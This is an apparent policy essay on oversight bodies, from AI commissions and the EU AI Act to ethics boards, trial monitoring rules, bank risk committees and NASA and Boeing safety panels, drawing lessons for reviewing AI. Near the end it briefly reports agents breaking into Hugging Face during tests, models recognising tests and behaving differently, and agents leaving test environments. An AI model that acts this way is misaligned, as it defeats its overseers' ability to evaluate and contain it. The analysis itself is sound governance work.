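The commissioners raised private money to keep working after their official mandate ended, and in December 2005 they graded the government on each recommendation. The government received one A−, 12 Bs, 9 Cs, 12 Ds and 5 Fs, with two incompletes. Few such bodies follow up in this way. The Institute for Government found almost exactly this kind of follow-up missing in Britain, and it would be easy to write into an AI commission's mandate.

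The commission recommended that a single strong committee, or one in each chamber of Congress, oversee intelligence, because responsibility was spread too widely. This was one of its least successful recommendations, as members of Congress mostly kept the committees they had. Hickenlooper's proposal faces the same obstacle, and Cruz's objection was the first sign of it.

| Body | Mandate | Time to report | How specific it was | What became law |
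|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI working group | Guide the Senate on AI | About a year | A spending target; otherwise mostly topics for committees | No general AI safety law |
| National Security Commission on AI | Advise on AI and national security | Two and a half years | Draft legislative text | Several measures, mostly offices, plans and funding |
| California's 2025 group | Advise on frontier AI policy | Nine months | Principles, no bill | SB 53, without audits |
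| California's 2026 group | Answer four questions about existing law | Two months | Named duties, some with numbers | Nothing by early December 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence | Yearly | No policy advice, by design | Not its purpose |
| Aspin-Brown Commission | Review the intelligence agencies | 17 months | Detailed changes to management | A few new posts |
| 9/11 Commission | Explain the attacks and prevent others | 20 months | 41 recommendations | Major laws in 2004 and 2007 |

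The successful bodies were not consistently faster or slower than the unsuccessful ones. The 9/11 Commission took longer than the Senate's working group, and both took longer than California's first panel, which led to a law three months after it reported. Democrats control California's governorship and both houses of its legislature, so a panel's proposals can become law more easily there than in Washington. Seven cases are too few to show how much a body's success depended on the quality of its work and how much on political luck.

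### Laws that combine a body with a duty

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind that underlie products such as ChatGPT. It makes the European Commission, which despite its name is the EU's permanent executive, responsible for enforcing them.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and run its own tests on the model. It can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever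 is higher.

The duty to notify passes the five-part test more clearly than almost any promise a company has made. Its weakness is that it relies on the amount of computation, which is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. The law partly deals with this by letting the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This fits the argument from incomplete contracts that a body should cover the cases a rule misses.

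Independent experts also helped make the other duties more exact. Thirteen of them led the drafting of a code of practice, with comments from about a thousand participants, and finished in July 2025 after roughly nine months. The code specifies what a safety framework must contain and sets deadlines for reporting different kinds of incident. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. The panel produced testable commitments, but unlike most panels, it had the advantage of a law that already placed duties on companies.

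The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. There is very little evidence yet of how it will use that power, and none from a case where it ordered a leading American company to withdraw an important model.

California's two new auditing laws are at an even earlier stage. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Apparently, an earlier version of SB 813 would have given some of this work to a new commission, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the governor's order assigns it to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete its work on the auditor registry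 by 1 December 2027.

These laws provide for qualified auditors but don't seem to require frontier developers to use them, since the November panel still recommended mandatory testing. They also leave open who chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The panel suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, and that the state be able to revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise.

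Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers, a requirement that California's legislators removed from SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 315 with the California and New York laws. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. No public record yet shows what an auditor does under the Illinois law after finding a serious problem, or whether a company would delay a model because of one.

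SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so it has had the most time to influence conduct. It did not prevent that summer's incidents and was not well designed to, because it mainly requires companies to describe their safety measures and report what goes wrong. Its penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. For a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $40 billion, that is about 13 minutes of revenue, while the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion.

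## Studies of review committees in medicine, banking and aerospace

Nobody can yet test statistically whether AI review bodies prevent harm, because only a dozen or so companies build frontier models and most keep their committees' decisions secret. Hospitals, banks and aerospace organisations have had similar bodies for decades, and researchers have studied them by submitting fake applications, comparing losses and investigating accidents.

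### One study, many ethics boards

American hospitals and universities have research ethics boards called institutional review boards. A trial of an experimental drug or device legally needs the approval of one of these boards before it can start. Thousands of research ethics boards apply much the same principles, so researchers can send one study to several of them and compare the answers.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, submitted identical documents to 12 ethics committees, with help from the British agency responsible for them. The proposed trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions. Committee members did not know that other committees had the same application. Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. One was satisfied with a written reply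 of 164 words, while another needed 5,227.

All three rejections concerned opt-out consent, under which a baby joins the trial unless the parents object. Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on this. A written rule would probably have removed most of the disagreement, though it might have been the wrong rule for all 12. Only 27 of the 88 committees the agency approached agreed to take part, so the results may not be typical.

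American boards differ just as much. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) follows one study through review at 43 clinics for military veterans. One clinic exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The research team spent about 4,680 hours getting approvals. Most of the changes the boards required were to the wording of consent forms, and two boards insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, from a sister publication of Relias Media, describes a survey in which approval of an identical study took from one day to 303. "Expedited" reviews took a median of 30 days, five days longer than reviews by the full board.

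*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a congressional committee, describes a test of three independent review boards by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Investigators invented a company, a researcher and a surgical device, then sent each board a deliberately vague plan for testing the device. Two boards asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board thought the plan was "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. It had accepted a false claim that the regulator had already cleared the device, which it could have checked in a public database.

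The board that approved the fake device later closed, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The GAO chose boards with light paperwork, so one in three is not a general failure rate, but a dishonest company would choose the same way. The investigators also set up a fake board that advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company sent it a plan involving invasive surgery. The White House Accord lets AI companies choose their own auditors, so they could also shop for a lenient one.

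### Whether ethics boards protect anyone

Inconsistent boards could still protect people, but hardly anyone has measured whether they do. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) covers 198 studies of ethics review. None was a controlled trial, and only seven included research participants. About three quarters examined administrative processes. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of these defined either term precisely enough to measure it.

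Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, warned that audits of research ethics committees mostly check their structure and procedures. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 American boards had not assessed how well the boards protect participants. One of the agencies aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year. By June 2024 the agencies had formed a working group and consulted experts, but the GAO still considered its recommendation only partly addressed.

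The best argument for the boards comes from the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for 40 years, until press reports ended the study in 1972. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring ethics boards for much federally funded research. A functioning board would be very unlikely to approve such a study now, and researchers who expect a refusal may never propose one. This deterrence could be the boards' main benefit, but studies that are never proposed leave no record to count. The evidence is therefore compatible with boards preventing flagrant abuse while handling ordinary cases inconsistently.

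The GAO listed mock applications among the ways to measure a board's effectiveness, and a similar method would suit AI. A regulator that licenses AI auditors, as California plans to, could send several of them the same test results with a serious flaw hidden inside and see who found it. This would test their ability to find flaws, which a list of their qualifications can't measure.

### Stanford's review of AI research

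American ethics boards mostly ignore AI research because federal rules require them to consider risks to the people in a study, not the long-range effects of applying its findings. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (*ESR*, 2021) set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University to fill this gap, and gave it influence by tying it to research funding.

Researchers applying for a grant from a university AI institute had to describe their project's risks to society and how its design would reduce them. The institute first chose proposals on merit. A panel of professors from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology then reviewed the chosen proposals, with at least two members reading each one. Panel members could accept a proposal or ask the researchers to respond to their concerns, and the institute released the grant only when the review was complete.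 The panel could recommend against funding a project, but the institute made the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Panel members raised new ethical issues about 26 of the smaller projects, most often possible harm to particular groups of people.

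Some teams responded with fairly definite commitments. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel worried that the software might replace teachers or neglect students who were likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room and to test how well it worked for different groups of students. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. That team promised to explain its design's privacy features in every paper, which is easy to check but wouldn't stop a company from leaving those features out.

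Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 responded. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four could point to concrete changes, and two of those changes were significant. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence work that had barely begun. One researcher couldn't act on the panel's advice because the team had already collected its data.

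This is promising evidence about early review, but it comes from researchers describing their own behaviour. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear what they would have done without the review. Some had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The panel never ended a review in disagreement with a team, so nobody learned whether the institute would have refused to fund a project it wanted.

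The timing and the money still seem important. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that ordinary grant applications give researchers little incentive to mention harms, because the criteria emphasise public benefits. AI conferences review ethics after researchers have finished the work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that after the NeurIPS conference introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. A conference can keep a paper out of its proceedings, but the researchers already have the model. For an AI company, the equivalent of Stanford's arrangement would be to withhold computing power for a training run until reviewers had finished their work.

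### Trial committees and their numerical rule

Clinical trials are the clearest case of a review body working with a numerical rule set in advance. Many large trials have a monitoring committee that sees the results while the trial is running. According to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, these committees usually have three to nine outside experts, who meet once or twice a year and keep the results from the researchers. Formally, they only advise the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision but almost always accepts their recommendation.

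The committee needs a special rule because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a new drug is no better or worse than the old one. A standard test at the 5 percent level will wrongly show a difference 5 percent of the time. If the committee runs that test at five evenly spaced points and stops the trial at the first apparent difference, the chance of a false result rises to 14.2 percent. With 20 checks, it is almost 25 percent.

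Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used solution in 1979. Their rule uses *z*, the difference between the treatments divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. For five checks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, counting differences in either direction, the committee needs at check *i* a value of at least:

*zᵢ* = 2.04 × √(5/*i*)

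At the first check this is 2.04 × √5, or about 4.56. At the last it is 2.04, slightly more than the 1.96 that a trial with no early checks would need.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 matched pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient gets the new drug and the other gets the old one, and doctors record which patient does better. If the drugs are equally good, the standard error of the new drug's lead is the square root of the number of pairs.

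| Check | Pairs so far | *z* needed | Two-sided *p*-value | Smallest winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 133 to 67 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 233 to 167 |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 333 to 267 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 0.0226 | 433 to 367 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 0.0414 | 533 to 467 |

The lead needed to stop the trial is 66 pairs at every check. To reach it by the first check, the new drug must win about two thirds of the first 200 pairs, while 53 percent of the full 1,000 would be enough at the end. An unadjusted test would have stopped the trial at the first check with a result of 114 to 86, a lead that could easily shrink as more patients joined.

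Early stopping needs stronger evidence for practical reasons too. Staff may still be learning the procedures, and a trial stopped when its results happen to look good will exaggerate the benefit. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not, and found considerably larger effects in the trials that stopped early. The O'Brien-Fleming rule also requires few extra patients. In a worked example from the University of Athens, a trial with five checks needs about 3 percent more patients than one with no early checks, compared with about 21 percent more if the committee uses the same *z* of 2.41 at every check.

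The rule worked as intended in a trial of AZT, a drug doctors hoped would prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The researchers had planned for 636 pairs of mothers and infants. According to the University of Washington slides, after 363 births, 13 infants in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV. This gave a *z* of 4.03, well above the roughly 2.7 that the five-check rule would require at that point. The monitoring committee recommended ending enrolment and offering AZT to the women still in the trial.

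### When a committee departs from its rule

A committee may have good reason to continue a trial after the results cross the stopping boundary. The boundary applies to one outcome, but the members may also need to know about side effects, how long the benefit lasts, or whether doctors would believe a shortened trial. Under the *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a study of speech therapy, the committee looks for both very strong proof and evidence that might change how doctors treat patients. Under the *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, the committee assesses new evidence from outside the trial, as well as the quality of the data and signs of harm.

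The protocol in *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent to reduce malaria* allows the trial to continue after its results cross the statistical boundary for stopping early for benefit, and notes that this doesn't increase the risk of a false positive. Declaring success before reaching the boundary would increase that risk. An expert group that advises on such trials strongly recommends against stopping early for benefit, because the trials should demonstrate value to public health. But continuing raises an ethical problem, because patients in the comparison group go on without a treatment that seems to work.

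Committees that monitor clinical trials generally need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that doctors already gave to many heart attack survivors to prevent irregular heartbeats. In 1989 its monitoring committee found that 56 of 730 patients taking two of the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, and the trial stopped giving patients those drugs. The committee had access to the results and a rule for interpreting them, and within about two years it overturned many cardiologists' belief that the drugs would save lives.

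In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a way to revise the schedule of checks during a trial. They suggested fixing in advance how much of the allowed false-alarm risk the trial may use by each stage, while leaving the number of checks open. In another University of Athens example, a committee adds an extra check three quarters of the way through. The *p*-value needed at the end then falls from 0.0161 to 0.0124, a stricter threshold that the committee can calculate before adding the check. A safety framework could work similarly by letting a company delay a promised test only if it accepted a lower capability threshold in the meantime.

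These committees are effective despite having no formal veto, which seems to contradict the argument that a body needs the power to stop the work it reviews. They probably have influence because they see the results before the sponsor's researchers do, and because a sponsor that ignored a crossed stopping boundary would have to explain itself to regulators, journals and patients. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) recommends that researchers state in advance who will see the early results, what the stopping guidelines are, and who makes the final decision.

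### Risk committees in banks

The effect of internal oversight is easier to measure in banking, because there are many banks and they publish their losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large American bank holding companies. A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and the board's risk committee met often and had a member with banking experience.

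During the 2007–2008 financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better shareholder returns. In an earlier version of the study, which covered the 74 largest listed companies, Ellul and Yerramilli also found that those with high scores in 2006 held less of the private mortgage debt that lost so much value in the crisis.

Strong risk management may not have caused any of this. A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this by measuring risk management before the losses occurred and adjusting for differences in size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's incentives. They also compared each company with itself from 2000 to 2008, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution. Since a bad year might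 prompt a bank to hire a stronger risk officer, they also used a statistical model that allows past risk to influence a bank's present controls.

The relationship held in all of these checks, but they can't rule out a change in attitude that affected both, such as a new chief executive who strengthened the risk department and cut risky lending in the same year. The result is still better evidence than anything available for AI companies.

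The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a stricter test. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some already had them, while others had to add them whether they were cautious or not. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* used this difference as a natural experiment and found no sign that the new committees or officers reduced risk. The paper suggests they might fail because a bank can comply with the law but treat the committee as a nuisance, an explanation that resembles Meyer and Rowan's theory.

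The two findings are compatible. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and independent risk managers were, while the law mainly required banks to have them. Banks that chose strong risk managers may also have wanted to listen to them. This suggests that a law requiring every AI developer to have a safety committee would achieve little unless it also specified what the committee sees and controls.

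Other studies suggest that written risk limits and working controls help banks avoid large losses. *Risk governance* found that banks performed better and had a lower risk of extreme losses when their boards adopted "risk appetite" practices, in which directors decide how much risk the bank will accept. *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, by Baugh, Ege and Yust, studied banks from 2005 to 2017 and found that those that disclosed a serious weakness in their controls were more likely to suffer large losses later. Both results are associations, and differences in how cautious the banks already were could again explain them.

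Silicon Valley Bank had a board risk committee and written limits on its risk from rising interest rates, but it still failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded those limits. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. That year, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which made the measured risk smaller without changing the actual risk. AI companies can game their tests in a similar way, so changes to a measurement need to be controlled as tightly as changes to the threshold.

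### NASA's safety panel and Boeing's safety committee

In aerospace the evidence comes from investigations of individual accidents, which are more detailed than the bank studies but much harder to generalise from. Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, a year after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. Its members were outside experts who could examine NASA's work and make recommendations but couldn't stop a launch.

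In the years before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned about tight budgets, ageing equipment and postponed safety improvements. Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told Congress in April 2002 that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. The New York Times later reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members around that time. Some of them thought NASA was punishing them for their criticism, while NASA said it wanted new expertise.

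*Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The panel's warnings had been broadly right, but they did not single out the foam or identify a condition under which NASA should stop flying, so NASA could agree that money was short and still approve the next launch.

NASA's written specifications said the tank should not shed debris that could damage the shuttle, but investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable photographs. Because the earlier shuttles had returned safely, managers came to treat the foam loss as routine maintenance. No independent body, including the safety panel, had the job of enforcing the rule. The investigators recommended creating an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and approve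 every exception to them. This is close to the combination of a rule and public waivers that did best in the earlier calculation with invented numbers. All nine members of the safety panel resigned in September 2003, a month after the investigators' report.

Boeing's directors had much more formal power. They created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. A Delaware court later allowed shareholders to sue the directors over their earlier oversight, partly because the board had lacked a committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to further changes, such as adding a director with experience in aviation safety.

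On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the panel at the factory to repair damaged rivets, and Boeing had no record of the removal. The investigators blamed inadequate training, guidance and supervision, and noted that Boeing had known for years that workers were not following its procedure for removing parts.

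A committee of directors could have asked how often workers broke that procedure and set a deadline for fixing the problem, though it could not have checked the bolts itself. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had this information. A separate expert panel, which reported to the US aviation regulator in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. If they were right, the directors were unlikely to hear about problems, whatever powers the committee had.

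After the accident, the regulator limited Boeing to making 38 of the aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the quality of the work. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Anyone could check compliance by counting the aircraft, and Boeing could not exempt itself. The accident shows that a board with a new committee, full legal authority and a strong reason to care about safety can still miss a basic failure on the factory floor. It doesn't prove that the committee was useless, since the committee may have prevented other accidents.

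### What carries over to AI

| Body | Information | Authority | Independence | Rule fixed in advance | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics boards | What researchers submit | Can refuse a study | Some compete for clients | Mostly general principles | Inconsistent decisions; protection unmeasured |
| Stanford's review | Proposals and replies | Can hold up funding, not refuse it | Professors reviewing colleagues | None | Changes that researchers reported |
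| Trial monitoring committees | Results the researchers can't see | Advisory, but sponsors nearly always agree | Outside experts | A numerical boundary | Early stops, even against medical opinion |
| Strong risk managers in banks | The bank's own data | Seniority inside the bank | Employees, separate from lending | Often risk limits | Smaller losses in the crisis |
| NASA's panel before *Columbia* | Access to NASA's work | Advisory | NASA could replace members | None it could enforce | Warnings did not stop flights |
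| Boeing's safety committee | Not public, probably mostly from managers | Full powers of a board | Company directors | None published | Did not prevent the 2024 failure |

Good information appears to matter more than formal authority in these cases. Trial committees have no veto, but they see the decisive data first. Boeing's directors could have stopped a production line but may not have known that they should. Independence seems to help when members also have access to the facts. NASA's panel was fairly independent until the agency found it inconvenient, but its warnings were too general for managers to act on. The comparison is rough because these fields differ in many other ways and the best-documented failures are the famous ones.

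Unlike AI bodies, trial committees also have a measurement that nearly everyone accepts. Doctors can count deaths in two similar groups of patients. A company deciding whether to release a model has one model, no comparison group, and tests that may not predict what the model will do outside the laboratory. The model may also be able to recognise a test and behave differently, which a heart drug can't do. Copying the O'Brien-Fleming numbers into a safety framework would therefore make no sense.

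The reasoning behind the numbers is still useful, because repeated testing can mislead an AI company in the opposite direction. Suppose a test has an 80 percent chance of catching a dangerous model, and the company may repeat it until the model passes. If the runs were independent, the model would have a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). Real runs are rarely independent, so the chance is probably lower, but the company should still fix the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them. A review body could enforce this without judging how dangerous the model is.

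AI incidents can also unfold much faster than medical trials. A monitoring committee that meets twice a year can supervise a trial lasting several years. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within about a week of the company restarting its tests, so a committee with the same timetable would have learned of it months later. AI bodies therefore have to rely more on automatic stops and staff who can act at once, and use their meetings to check whether those stops worked.

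The shortage of comparable cases will last longer. Suppose AI companies without a good review body had a 20 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and a good body halved that chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study would need about 200 company-years of data from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Twelve companies would take about 33 years to produce that much data, even if every company-year counted as an independent case. Researchers could learn sooner from smaller, more frequent events, such as agents leaving a test environment, if the companies published in a common form how often this happens and how long staff take to stop the agents.
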